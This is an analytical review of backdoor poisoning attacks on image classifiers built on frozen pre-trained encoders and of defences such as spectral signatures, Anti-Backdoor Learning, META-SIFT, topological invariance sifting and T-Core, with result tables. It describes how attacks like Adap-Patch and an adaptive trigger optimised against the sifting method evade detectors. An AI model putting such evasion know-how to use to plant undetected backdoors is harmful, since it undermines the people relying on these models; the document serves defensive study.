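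Removing the poisoned images from the data was not enough to remove the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues left out the step that pushes the selected images apart, the ASR on CIFAR-10 was still 86.4% at the end of training. They think the encoder settles into a state that already performs well on clean images, so further clean training changes it too little to erase the backdoor. When they included the step, the ASR was low even after the remaining clean pre-training. Measuring the ASR at that point is a better test of removal than measuring it immediately after a repair, but Zhu and colleagues do not report what happens when a user later fine-tunes the whole encoder.

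DIFT also requires the provider to know which classes the images contain and to have clean examples of each, which is difficult for a huge collection from the web. An attack that spreads out its poisoned images might escape the search for crowded regions. DIFT also does not protect against attacks that plant a backdoor after pre-training, such as BadEncoder and DRUPE. Zhu and colleagues leave defences against those attacks to future work.

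## Poisoned fine-tuning data on top of a frozen encoder

A classifier built on a clean, frozen encoder can still have a backdoor if somebody has tampered with the fine-tuning data. Zhang and colleagues took a clean encoder pre-trained on STL-10, poisoned the CIFAR-10 training set with BadNets, and trained only a three-layer head. The classifier was 85.04% accurate on ordinary images, but it labelled 92.21% of triggered images from other classes as birds, the target class.

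The head can learn the backdoor because a clean encoder still responds to the trigger. Adding a patch to a picture shifts its embedding, and the head can use that shift if it is similar for many pictures. If the training images with the patch are labeled "bird", the head lowers its loss by treating the shift as evidence of a bird. The backdoor is then entirely in the head. A trigger that didn't change the embedding would fail, because the head would receive the same input with or without it.

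### Four families of dataset poisoning

BadNets and Blended add their triggers to pictures from other classes and change the labels to the target class. The CIFAR-10 test added 1,250 such pictures to 5,000 real bird pictures, so a fifth of the images labelled "bird" were poisoned. Anyone who looked through them would notice aeroplanes and trucks. SIG avoids this by adding a wave pattern only to pictures that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct and the classifier learns the wave as another feature of birds.

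WaNet warps each picture slightly. The changed pixels differ from picture to picture, which leaves no fixed pattern for a defender to search for.

Attacks in the fourth family are designed to keep poisoned images from forming a separate group in the network's features. TaCT's trigger is meant to work on only one source class. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 version, truck images with the trigger are labeled "bird", while dog, frog and horse images with the trigger keep their own labels. The network therefore has to combine the trigger with evidence of a truck.

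*Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) introduces two attacks, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch, that keep the correct labels on some of the triggered images. A network that relied on the trigger alone would misclassify those images, so it has to learn a weaker association that also depends on the image's ordinary content. The attacker puts weakened, varied versions of the trigger in the training images and uses the full trigger only on the finished model.

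The table shows how well each attack worked when Zhang and colleagues trained only the head and used no defence. The ASR excludes images from the target class.

| Attack | What the attacker does | ASR on GTSRB | ASR on ImageNet-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Adds a patch and changes the label | 95.02% | 92.85% |
| Blended | Mixes in a pattern and changes the label | 90.39% | 40.42% |
| SIG | Adds a wave and keeps the correct label | 74.37% | 55.33% |
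| WaNet | Warps each image slightly | 8.81% | 3.33% |
| TaCT | Ties the trigger to one source class | 89.20% | 95.00% |
| Adap-Blend | Varies a blended pattern and keeps some correct labels | 69.73% | 24.06% |
| Adap-Patch | Varies a patch and keeps some correct labels | 28.20% | 6.48% |

TaCT's figures presumably count only images from the source class, because the attack is designed to affect only those. WaNet hardly works on either dataset, and Adap-Patch works poorly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low rates of WaNet and the two adaptive attacks to their use of different patterns on different images. The frozen encoder may also contribute, because the head can use only what the embedding already records, while training every layer can produce a new feature for a subtle warp. Running the same attacks with full fine-tuning would show how much each explanation matters.

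### Searching for the poisoned images

One way to defend against dataset poisoning is to find the poisoned images, discard them and train on the rest. Several detectors assume that poisoned images stand apart in the network's features. Activation clustering takes all the images with one label, splits their features from the last hidden layer into two clusters, and looks for a suspicious cluster. Spectral signatures gives each image the score

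s(x) = [(h(x) − μ)·v]²

where h(x) is the image's feature vector, μ is the average for its label, and v is the direction in which the features with that label vary most. The defender discards the images with the highest scores. SPECTRE refines this with estimates of the average and spread that outliers cannot easily distort.

The spectral score is useful only if the trigger causes much of the variation along v. Suppose a share ε of the images labelled "bird" is poisoned, and the trigger moves their features a distance Δ from those of real birds. This adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance in that direction. With a fifth of the images poisoned, a shift of 4 adds 2.56 and a shift of 1 adds only 0.16. If real birds have a variance of 1 in their most variable direction, the larger shift will determine v, but the smaller one may barely affect it.

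Other detectors look at the loss. Confusion training trains a network on the suspect images with their given labels and, at the same time, on known clean images with random wrong labels:

L = λ·ℓ(suspect images, given labels) + (1 − λ)·ℓ(clean images, random labels)

The wrong labels disrupt what the network has learned about ordinary birds and trucks. The clean images do not contain the trigger, so the network should still associate the trigger with the target class. The images with the lowest loss afterwards are therefore suspect. ASSET also trains in opposite directions on clean and suspect images.

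These methods work well in the settings they were designed for. According to Qi and colleagues, SPECTRE and a related method were claimed to find nearly all poisoned images with very few false alarms. *ASSET* (2023) says that confusion training had the best reported results for networks trained end to end on labelled data. Zhang and colleagues tested detectors on CIFAR-10 with only the head trainable. After each detector had removed its suspects, they trained a head on the remaining images and measured the ASR. None of the detectors worked well enough. The table also includes STRIP, which looks at how uncertain the classifier's predictions are.

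| Detector | BadNets images found | Clean images discarded (BadNets test) | ASR afterwards (BadNets) | Blended images found | ASR afterwards (Blended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.21% | – | 89.12% |
| STRIP | 6.08% | 6.18% | 87.16% | 6.00% | 83.01% |
| Activation clustering | 71.92% | 5.61% | 76.02% | 0.00% | 82.48% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.76% | 37.19% | 59.24% | 64.48% | 39.21% |
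| SPECTRE | 22.16% | 37.89% | 74.80% | 29.44% | 68.60% |
| Confusion training | 0.00% | Not reported | 92.21% | 0.00% | 89.12% |
| ASSET | 32.16% | 1.23% | 64.68% | 22.88% | 87.10% |

Spectral signatures detected 622 (49.76%) of the 1,250 images poisoned with BadNets in a training set of 50,000. The method also discarded about 18,130 (37.19%) of the 48,750 clean images. This left 628 poisoned images among roughly 31,250, so the poisoned share only fell from 2.5% to 2.0%. Accuracy dropped from 85.04% to 78.33%, and the trigger still succeeded 59.24% of the time.

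The loss of clean images is mostly due to how many images the method discards, so it is weak evidence about the frozen encoder. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE each removed about 18,750 images in both tests, which is what a fixed quota of 1,875 for each of the ten classes would produce. Even if the detector ranked every poisoned image first, such a quota would remove at least 17,500 clean images, or 36% of them. Picking 1,875 of the 6,250 images labelled "bird" at random would find 30% of the poison. Spectral signatures had a higher detection rate than this, but SPECTRE's was slightly lower in both tests.

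Removing most of the poisoned images may not be enough to stop the attack. Activation clustering left only 351 BadNets images, yet the ASR was still 76.02%, higher than with spectral signatures, which left 628. The number of remaining poisoned images therefore does not determine the ASR by itself. Small drops in ASR are also hard to attribute to a detector. Against Blended, activation clustering found no poisoned images, but the ASR still fell by almost seven points. The drops with STRIP were no larger, at five and six points, and it discarded poisoned and clean images at about the same rate.

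### Why the poisoned images blend in

Zhang and colleagues explain that the frozen encoder leaves little room for poisoned and clean images to separate, because the features in the head's second-last layer are a linear transformation of the encoder's output. They describe the head as a multilayer perceptron with three linear layers, but do not say whether it applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between them, as such networks usually do. If it does, the features are not a linear transformation of the encoder's output. If it does not, the claim is correct, but the three layers are equivalent to a single matrix, W₃W₂W₁, and cannot draw any boundary that one layer could not.

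Linearity would not fully explain the failure anyway. A linear transformation can stretch one direction and shrink another, which may make a small existing gap much easier to detect. But it cannot create a better separation along any single direction than was already possible in the embedding, because each direction in the new features corresponds to a direction in the old ones.

A more important reason may be the training objective. Detectors compare poisoned images labelled "bird" with real birds, but training rewards the head for treating the two alike. For example, suppose a real bird has the embedding (1, 0), an aeroplane has (0.2, 0), and the trigger moves the aeroplane to (0.2, 1). If the head computes the single feature e₁ + 0.8e₂, the bird and the triggered aeroplane both get 1, while the ordinary aeroplane gets 0.2. The head has learned the backdoor, and a detector can't use this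 feature to distinguish the real bird from the poisoned one. Their embeddings still differ, so a detector might do better by examining the encoder's output.

Full training has the same objective, but every layer can adapt to the trigger. Qi and colleagues suggest two reasons why poisoned images then tend to be separable from clean ones. The network may learn a trigger signal strong enough to override everything else in the picture, or it may learn a shortcut for the poisoned images that has little to do with how it recognises the real class. A head on a frozen encoder can amplify a trigger's effect on the embedding, but it cannot change how the encoder processes the picture.

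Confusion training fails for a related reason. The random labels are supposed to disrupt the classification of clean images, but training only the head leaves few parameters for doing this. Many clean images still had a low loss afterwards, which made the poisoned ones hard to pick out. ASSET is the only detector in this comparison that is claimed to work for transfer learning, but it normally trains an additional full network, which the user in this scenario cannot do.

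### Suppressing what the network learns first

A second kind of defence tries to keep the network from learning the backdoor and does not require a clean dataset. It assumes that a network learns a trigger faster than it learns to recognise ordinary objects such as birds. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* by training a whole network on CIFAR-10 with a tenth of the images poisoned. For all nine attacks, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data.

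Simply removing low-loss images early in training does not work, because some poisoned images keep a high loss, and a few dozen can be enough for the strongest attacks. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) therefore begins by widening the gap. For each image with loss ℓ, it minimises

sign(ℓ − γ)·ℓ

where γ is a threshold. With γ = 0.5, training lowers a loss of 0.8 as usual but pushes a loss of 0.2 back up. Clean images should stay near the threshold, while poisoned images, which the network learns very quickly, should still fall below it. The method then isolates a small share of images with the lowest loss and trains on

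L = (average ℓ over the other images) − (average ℓ over the isolated images)

This makes the network unlearn the isolated images. Because the trigger is tied to one class, unlearning a few poisoned images should weaken that association for all of them. Li and colleagues report that isolating 1% of the data was effective even when half of the full dataset was poisoned. Across ten attacks, their models were almost as accurate as models trained on clean data, and the trigger succeeded about as often as random guessing.

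Zhang and colleagues tested ABL against BadNets on GTSRB, using a clean encoder. The training set had 39,209 images, 562 of them poisoned. The "expected by chance" column is calculated from these totals.

| Share isolated | Images isolated | Poisoned images among them | Expected by chance | Accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | – | 77.51% | 91.12% |
| 1% | 392 | 0 | 6 | 46.70% | 64.92% |
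| 5% | 1,960 | 0 | 28 | 38.30% | 61.78% |
| 10% | 3,920 | 36 | 56 | 27.90% | 72.45% |
| 15% | 5,881 | 147 | 84 | 17.50% | 83.70% |
| 20% | 7,841 | 146 | 112 | 14.26% | 68.12% |

At 1%, every isolated image was clean, so ABL made the classifier unlearn 392 correct examples. The loss on those examples has no upper limit, so the damage spread to the rest of the task, and accuracy fell by over 30 points. The ASR also fell, probably because of the same damage, since ABL had not unlearned any poisoned images.

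The rows from 5% upwards are a less fair test. Only 1.4% of the images were poisoned, so even a perfect ranking would have put at least 1,398 clean images among the 1,960 isolated at 5%. Li and colleagues assume that the defender isolates a much smaller share of the images than the attacker poisoned. They also found that the network learns poisoned images faster when there are more of them, so the low poisoning rate may explain part of ABL's failure.

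The loss curves suggest that the training method matters too. When Zhang and colleagues trained a whole network from scratch, it learned poisoned images faster than clean ones. A network with a clean encoder and a new head learned BadNets images at about the same pace as clean images, and Blended images more slowly. This is plausible because pre-training has already given the encoder features for birds and road signs. The head only needs to connect those features to labels, so clean images are much easier to learn and the trigger is no longer learned faster.

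The premise partly holds again if the same trigger is also in the encoder. With BadEncoder's trigger in both the encoder and the fine-tuning data, the lowest 5% contained 401 of the 525 poisoned images. But the ASR stayed at 97.96%, and accuracy fell from 78.10% to 42.05%. When Zhang and colleagues isolated 15%, they caught 520 poisoned images and the ASR dropped to zero, but accuracy was only 17.51%.

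Causality-inspired Backdoor Defense (CBD) relies on the same premise. It first trains a network for a few epochs, so that it learns the backdoor but not much about the real classes. It then trains a second network, minimising the mutual information between the two networks' features so that the second learns what the first did not. On GTSRB with BadNets, the most aggressive setting reduced accuracy from 79.15% to 61.46% and the ASR from 96.36% to 77.48%. If the head learns clean and poisoned images at a similar pace, the first network captures some of both, and training pushes the second away from useful features as well as the trigger.

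### What full fine-tuning restores

Fine-tuning the whole network restores some of the separation that detectors need, but Zhang and colleagues' only evidence for this is t-SNE plots, which reduce many dimensions to two and can distort distances. The plots support their explanation, but they did not report how many poisoned images each detector found after full fine-tuning, so their results do not show how much safer a user would be.

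Qi and colleagues provide better evidence that the separation is common when a network trains from scratch. They found two groups within the target class for a range of earlier attacks, including TaCT, which was designed to reduce the separation. TaCT's designers had also shown that an improved cluster analysis could isolate its poisoned images perfectly. Qi and colleagues then built the Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch attacks as counterexamples, and report that both get past detectors of this kind. Full fine-tuning therefore makes simple attacks easier to find, but an attacker who anticipates the detector can still evade it.

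The pattern that identifies poisoned images also varies with the type of training. DIFT looked for them in the most crowded regions of a contrastive encoder's embedding space. But Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* that poisoned images in CLIP's training data have unusually sparse neighbourhoods. Traditional local outlier detectors found these images easily where existing backdoor detectors failed. The researchers also found an unintentional backdoor in the original CC3M dataset and showed that a popular public model had learned it.

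*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) says that early defences can offer strong protection, depending on the attack and on the defender's access to training data, trusted examples and the network's internal activations. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) considers most training-time defences largely ineffective against stealthy attacks and attacks that leave labels unchanged. Li and colleagues' results are more encouraging because they include two attacks that leave labels unchanged, but the researchers had full control over the training of the whole network.

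A user who can borrow a larger machine for a short time may want to fine-tune a whole network once to find suspicious images, discard that network, and train a head on the remaining data. This would help more against BadNets than against Adap-Patch, though Adap-Patch is much less effective when the final classifier has a frozen encoder.

### Repairing the head with clean images

If the user has some trusted images, they can also try to repair the poisoned head. I-BAU searches for one change δ that most increases the loss when added to many clean images, then trains the classifier to give the right labels anyway. It alternates between the two steps:

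minimise over the weights θ: the maximum over δ of the average ℓ(x + δ, y; θ)

The method works if the worst change it finds resembles the trigger. FT-SAM fine-tunes on clean images with an optimiser that looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change to them:

minimise over θ: the maximum over small changes e of the average ℓ(x, y; θ + e)

This moves the weights further from their poisoned values than ordinary fine-tuning does, which might barely change a classifier that already does well on clean images.

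In Zhang and colleagues' GTSRB tests, the classifier lost most of its accuracy after FT-SAM, and some backdoors still worked. After a repair with a tenth of the data, SIG's trigger succeeded 51.68% of the time. More clean data hardly helped. Against Blended, FT-SAM's accuracy rose from 22.24% with a tenth of the data to 27.58% with half, but the attack success rate (ASR) also rose, from 4.50% to 10.70%. I-BAU's accuracy against Blended was even lower, at 15.60% with half the data. Its ASR was only 0.48%, but this is of little value because the classifier misread about five signs in six.

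Zhang and colleagues conclude that clean and backdoor features are so entangled in the head that these methods cannot remove one without damaging the other. This explanation seems incomplete, because a new head trained only on the clean half of the data would contain no backdoor from the poisoned images and should recognise far more than a quarter of the signs. The collapse might be partly due to the repair methods themselves, for example if their settings are too aggressive for such a small network. Testing the methods over a range of learning rates, and comparing them with a new head trained on the same clean images, would separate the two explanations.

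## Finding clean examples inside a poisoned dataset

Repair methods such as I-BAU and FT-SAM need clean images to start from, and a user with only a suspect dataset has no images known to be clean. Zhang and colleagues propose looking for some in the suspect dataset itself. Purging the dataset would require finding nearly all the poisoned images, since a few hundred can keep a backdoor working, but a user who needs only some clean images can skip any that look doubtful. Zhang and colleagues also argue that poison takes many forms while clean images are more uniform, so a few typical clean images should be easy to find. The user can then use those to find more.

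Finding some clean images can be much easier than finding all the poisoned ones. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures, one of the detectors that failed on a frozen encoder, missed over a third of the images poisoned with the Blended attack. At the same poisoning rate, Zhang and colleagues also used its scores in reverse, keeping only the 1% of images that looked least suspicious. None of the 62 images they kept from the target class were poisoned.

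The reversal does not always help. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tried much the same thing with fully trained networks. Against the Blended attack, their selection from the target class contained about two thirds as many poisoned images as a random selection would have. Against a backdoor attack that leaves labels correct, it contained more poisoned images than a random one.

### How clean the trusted examples have to be

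Many defences need only a trusted set smaller than 1% of the training data, but they tolerate very little poison in it. Zeng and colleagues measured this by adding a few poisoned images to the trusted sets of several defences. The frequency detector in the table looks for traces of a trigger in an image's spatial frequencies.

| Defence | Poisoned images in the trusted set | Measure | With a clean set | With the contaminated set |
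|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Poisoned images found | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | ASR after repair | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 1,000 | ASR after repair | 18.83% | 62.67% |

A selection method therefore has to be almost perfect. If each image it picked had a one in a thousand chance of being poisoned, a set of 1,000 would be entirely clean only 37% of the time.

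People do not reach this standard either. Zeng and colleagues recruited 48 inspectors from three data-labelling companies and gave each of them 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of them poisoned. The inspectors missed an average of 10.8% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both the picture and its label, and more than 86% when the labels were correct. They also rejected 9.13% of the clean images.

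At those rates, if the poisoned images had wrong labels, inspectors would accept about 829 of 1,000 images, and 11 of those, or 1.3%, would still be poisoned. That is more than the 0.8% that disabled I-BAU. If the poisoned images had correct labels, about 9.5% of the accepted images would be poisoned, barely below the original 10%. CIFAR-10's pictures are only 32 × 32 pixels, so inspectors might do better with larger ones. Still, methods that begin with human-checked examples, such as *SAGE* (2026), may be starting with some poisoned ones.

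### Clean images are not always the most alike

Poisoned images share a trigger, which can make them more alike than clean ones. In one experiment by Zeng and colleagues, a tenth of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 carried the trigger of Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels correct. They trained a network on the data and used it to reconstruct a typical image of each class. When they selected the 100 dog pictures closest to the reconstructed dog, all 100 were poisoned. The network had probably learned to treat the trigger as the clearest sign of a dog, so the reconstructed dog resembled the trigger. When they used the average of the dog pictures' pixels instead, ten of the 100 selected pictures were poisoned, the number expected by chance.

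Similarity alone therefore cannot identify clean images. META-SIFT, the method that Zeng and colleagues propose, uses a different property. A network trained only on clean images should do badly on poisoned ones, because it has never seen the trigger or the false labels. The method looks for a subset B of the dataset D that solves

maximise over B: the total loss on D∖B of a network trained on B

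where D∖B is the rest of the data. If some poisoned images remain in B, the network learns the trigger and the loss on the other poisoned images falls. But a network trained only on poisoned images would also do badly on clean ones, so a high loss does not show which side is clean. To settle this, META-SIFT assumes that most images in each class are clean and requires B to contain at least half the data.

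Trying every subset is impossible, so META-SIFT gives each image a weight between 0 and 1. After one ordinary pass through the data, it makes a second pass, alternating between training the classifier on the weighted images and adjusting the weights to raise the loss on images with low weights. It repeats this with several networks and scores copies of each image that have been randomly cropped, rotated, flipped and blurred. It then selects the images in each class with the highest average weight.

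In all twelve CIFAR-10 tests, the 1,000 images that META-SIFT selected contained no poison. On GTSRB, the attack success rate of BadNets after I-BAU was 10.65% when I-BAU used images selected by META-SIFT, 12.58% when it used images known to be clean, and 96.55% when it used randomly selected images. META-SIFT can reliably select only up to about 5% of the dataset, which Zeng and colleagues consider too little to train an accurate model directly. It also trains several whole networks and needs a lot of memory.

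*CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses an outside model, CLIP, to separate a clean subset from the poisoned dataset, then passes that subset to defences that normally require clean data. The user must then trust CLIP, and an attacker can plant a backdoor in its image encoder too.

### Topological invariance sifting

Zhang and colleagues designed a selection method for users who train only the head. It first picks a seed set, a very small group of images it can identify as clean with high confidence. To find these images, the user trains a head on the whole suspect dataset and records each image's representation at three layers: the encoder's output and the first two layers of the head. Topological invariance sifting then goes through the classes one at a time.

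For each class, it clusters the images at each of three layers, using an algorithm that finds dense regions without fixing their number in advance. It keeps only images that lie in the largest cluster at all three layers. This is meant to exclude small clusters, which may consist of poisoned images.

It then ranks the remaining images by how well they keep their neighbours. Let Nˡ(x) be the 50 images nearest to x at layer l, and let D_k be all the images with the same label as x. The score is

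score(x) = number of images in N¹(x) ∩ N²(x) ∩ N³(x) ∩ D_k

and the images with the highest scores become seeds, up to 1% of the class.

Suppose a real bird's three lists share 20 images, 18 of which are labelled "bird", so its score is 18. For an aeroplane with a trigger and the label "bird", the nearest images may be mostly aeroplanes at the encoder's output but mostly birds in the head, because the head has learned to classify it as a bird. Its lists would share few images, so its score would be close to zero.

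This reasoning applies less well when the poisoned images are correctly labelled, since a clean encoder still represents a bird with a trigger as a bird. In same-trigger poisoning, the ranking could even place poisoned images above clean ones. The triggered images all have the target label, and a backdoored encoder may put them so close together that they remain one another's neighbours at every layer. The largest-cluster rule then has to exclude them.

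That rule can fail even when most of a class is clean. If 5,000 clean bird images formed five clusters of 1,000 each, a single cluster of 1,250 poisoned images would be the largest, even though four fifths of the class was clean. If clean and poisoned images all fell into one cluster, the rule would exclude nothing, and only the ranking could separate them.

### Sixty-two seeds from CIFAR-10

In the main CIFAR-10 test, the target class has 5,000 clean images and 1,250 poisoned ones, and the method draws 62 seeds from it. A random draw would include 62 × 0.2 ≈ 12 poisoned images. The probability of avoiding them all is approximately

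0.8⁶² ≈ 0.000001

or one in a million. Topological invariance sifting selected no poisoned images in this test for Blended. The table shows how many poisoned images each method selected from the target class as the share of Blended poison increased.

| Poisoned share of the class | Images selected | Expected by chance | SPECTRE | META-SIFT | Topological invariance sifting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
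| 10% | 55 | 5–6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 15% | 58 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 62 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 25% | 66 | 16–17 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 71 | 21 | 11 | 68 | 0 |

META-SIFT's results are erratic here: it makes no errors at 25% poisoning but selects almost nothing but poison at 30%. In the tests by Zeng and colleagues, which trained the whole network, it made no errors against Blended even when 40% of the target class was poisoned. The frozen encoder may explain the difference, because a head that cannot change the features is less able to do well on one part of the data and badly on another. Topological invariance sifting was also faster. It took 294 seconds on CIFAR-10, compared with 489 for META-SIFT and 457 for SPECTRE.

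Topological invariance sifting selected seeds with no poison in 212 of 225 settings, which covered nine attacks on each of five datasets at five poisoning rates. Success is less impressive when the method draws few seeds. STL-10 has only 500 clean images per class, so when a tenth of the target class was poisoned, the method drew just five seeds, and a random draw of five would have avoided the poison 59% of the time.

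Errors were more common on SVHN. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the extra digits in its images, which leave fewer images that clearly represent their class.

### Enlarging the seed set

Seed expansion turns the seeds into a clean subset large enough for further training. In each round, the user trains a new head on the dataset, then continues training it with the loss from confusion training. This loss is a weighted sum of the loss on untrusted images with their given labels and the loss on trusted images with random wrong labels. Seed expansion uses the opposite end of the results from confusion training.

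The random labels raise the loss on many untrusted images that resemble the trusted ones, while images with the trigger can keep a low loss. Confusion training failed as a detector on a frozen encoder because many clean images also kept a low loss. Seed expansion instead adds the 5% of untrusted images with the highest loss, which Zhang and colleagues found to be almost all clean. Accidentally mislabelled images can also have a high loss, so the subset may contain wrong labels even if it has no triggers.

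Starting from 1% of the data, the subset reaches 10% in two rounds and half in 14. The table gives the number of poisoned images, including any poisoned seeds, in subsets of different sizes when a fifth of the target class was poisoned.

| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images in the dataset | Subset of 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 1,250 | 1 | 4 | 13 | 32 |
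| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 1,250 | 0 | 0 | 115 | 387 |
| STL-10, BadNets | 125 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| SVHN, SIG | 2,117 | 7 | 11 | 29 | 83 |
| SVHN, Adap-Patch | 2,646 | 2 | 7 | 141 | 300 |

Expanding the subset adds little poison at first. In all 35 combinations of dataset and attack, poisoned examples made up at most 0.2% of the subset when it was 10% of the dataset, and at most about 0.35% when it was 20%. Zhang and colleagues give the default size as 20% in one place and 10% in another, and both look reasonable given these figures.

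They also say that contamination stays below 1% when the subset reaches half the data, but their counts contradict this. The 387 poisoned images on CIFAR-10 are 1.5% of the subset, and the 82 on STL-10 are 3.3%. The STL-10 subset was even more contaminated than the full dataset, which was 2.5% poisoned. All 82 entered after the subset had passed 30% of the data. Each round takes the images with the highest loss, so later rounds must choose from lower-loss images, where clean and poisoned ones are mixed.

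A poisoned seed could make this worse. If the head learns random labels for an image with the trigger, the trigger predicts the target class less reliably, so other poisoned images may get a higher loss and enter the subset. With SIG on SVHN, six of the several hundred seeds were poisoned, but expanding the subset to 10% of the data added only one more poisoned image.

### Poisoned majorities and small classes

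Both selection methods assume that clean images outnumber poisoned ones in every class. When Zeng and colleagues tested META-SIFT with 40% poison, its CIFAR-10 selections were still entirely clean. With 50%, it selected poisoned images under every attack, and they made up about 12% to 32% of its selections from the affected classes. Topological invariance sifting has no published results above 30% poison.

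Zeng and colleagues consider a poisoned majority unlikely in practice, and point out that an attacker would have to control 200 million image–text pairs to poison half of CLIP's training data. But the assumption of a clean majority applies to each class separately, so an attacker can concentrate on a rare one. The smallest class in GTSRB has 210 images, so 211 additional poisoned ones would outnumber them. An attacker who leaves labels correct could instead add the trigger to 106 of the existing images, without enlarging the class.

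Small classes are a problem even when little of the data is poisoned. Selecting one per cent of a class of 210 images gives two seeds, and a class with fewer than 100 images gives none unless the user selects a larger share. The 50 nearest neighbours would also make up a large part of such a class, so they would be a weaker guide to whether an image is typical. This matters for medical data, where the rarest condition may be the one an attacker most wants the classifier to miss. Zhang and colleagues name scarce data as a key limitation.

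### An attacker who knows the method

An attacker who knows how topological invariance sifting works can design a trigger that makes poisoned images look typical. Zhang and colleagues gave such an attacker the encoder and the dataset. The attacker runs the sifting on clean data, takes the seeds of the target class, and looks for one change δ that solves

minimise over δ: the average over images x and layers l of ‖hˡ(x + δ) − s̄ˡ‖

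where hˡ is the output of layer l and s̄ˡ is its average over the target class's seeds. The perturbation budget limits how far δ may change any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. The ASR with the defence is for the final classifier, after expansion and all later training.

| Perturbation budget | ASR without a defence | ASR with the defence | Poisoned seeds |
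|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.71% | 5.65% | 0 |
| 8 | 96.08% | 13.42% | 1 |
| 12 | 96.51% | 21.49% | 4 |
| 16 | 96.75% | 92.52% | 38 |

The defence works well at the lowest budget, weakens at 8 and 12, and fails at 16. Part of the remaining ASR may not come from a backdoor. The attacker chose δ because it moves ordinary images towards the target class inside the encoder, so it could also mislead a classifier trained on clean data, as an adversarial example does. This does not explain the 38 poisoned seeds, which show that the selection failed.

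Zhang and colleagues call the budget needed to defeat the method significant, but a change of 16 is only about 6% of the scale. Zeng and colleagues tested human inspectors on a group of attacks with correct labels, including a trigger with the same limit. The inspectors missed more than 86% of the poisoned images in that group.

META-SIFT did better against attackers who knew how it worked. Zeng and colleagues added noise to the poisoned images, either to lower the images' loss on a clean network or to raise the weights that META-SIFT had given them. META-SIFT still selected 1,000 clean images every time. But the noise also reduced the ASR of the Narcissus attack from 100% to below 10%. The BadNets result is more convincing because that attack still had an ASR of around 90% after the noise was added.

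The attacker in the test of topological invariance sifting had access to the user's encoder, which someone who only contaminates the user's data normally does not know. A supplier of both the encoder and the data would have that access, and so might anyone who correctly guesses which popular public encoder the user will download.

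## Training a clean model from a suspect encoder and suspect data

Even when the user has a clean subset of about a tenth of the data, the encoder may still contain a backdoor, and the subset may be too small to train an accurate classifier. Trusted Core Bootstrapping (T-Core), the complete defence designed by Zhang and colleagues, uses the subset to address both problems. It first chooses which of the encoder's channels to keep, then trains on a growing pool of images that starts with the clean subset.

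### Choosing which channels to keep

An encoder contains normalisation layers, which rescale and shift each channel's output before passing it on. T-Core begins by damaging the classifier through these layers alone. The user takes the suspect encoder g and a head f trained on the whole suspect dataset D, and changes only the normalisation parameters θ_norm to solve

maximise over θ_norm: the average ℓ(f(g(x)), y) over D

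The user stops when training accuracy drops below 20%. The head and the weights that detect patterns stay the same, but the signals now reach the head in the wrong proportions.

The second step repairs the damage using the clean subset. Each channel k has a mask value m_k between 0 and 1, which multiplies the channel's weights. All the values start at 1, and the user trains nothing else:

minimise over m: the average ℓ(f(g_m(x)), y) over the clean subset

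where g_m is the damaged encoder with the mask applied. Because no value can rise above 1, training can repair the classifier only by turning channels down. Suppose the damaged classifier's score for "truck", minus its score for the nearest rival, is 2m₁ − 3m₂ on a picture of a truck. With both values at 1 the result is −1, so the classifier is wrong. Lowering m₁ would make this worse, while lowering m₂ to 0 raises the result to 2. Training therefore keeps the first channel and switches off the second. Without the earlier damage, the classifier would already be right about most clean images, and the loss would do little to tell the channels apart.

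T-Core then returns to the original encoder. In each layer, it keeps the 90% of channels with the highest mask values and gives the other 10% new random weights. Later training updates only the head and these reinitialized channels.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the repair favours clean channels because it rewards whatever helps to classify clean images, but it may also keep a channel that responds only to the trigger. Such a channel may be inactive on clean images, in which case its mask value receives no gradient and stays at 1, so T-Core keeps it. Clean fine-tuning can leave it unchanged for the same reason. The damage in the first step may alter the channel's input enough to make it respond to clean images, but this is not guaranteed.

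In tests, the filter still worked against all five encoder attacks. The table shows some results, with accuracy first and attack success rate (ASR) second. The user had a clean subset of 20% for filtering and a clean dataset for the training that followed.

| Encoder attack | Task | No defence | Filtered, only the head trained | Filtered, head and new channels trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | GTSRB | 80.77% / 99.63% | 63.70% / 1.12% | 90.07% / 0.43% |
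| BadEncoder | STL-10 | 76.58% / 98.51% | 64.46% / 0.01% | 76.26% / 0.90% |
| DRUPE | SVHN | 72.99% / 92.71% | 74.09% / 5.23% | 92.20% / 2.82% |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 75.31% / 44.90% | 50.83% / 2.54% | 62.42% / 0.74% |
| CorruptEncoder | ImageNet-10 | 82.35% / 58.46% | 63.59% / 2.61% | 84.53% / 0.36% |

On SVHN, distillation left DRUPE with an ASR of 57.69%, and filtering reduced it to 5.23% before any channels were retrained. The last two figures in that row are less certain, because Zhang and colleagues report the same pair for BadEncoder on SVHN, which may be a copying error.

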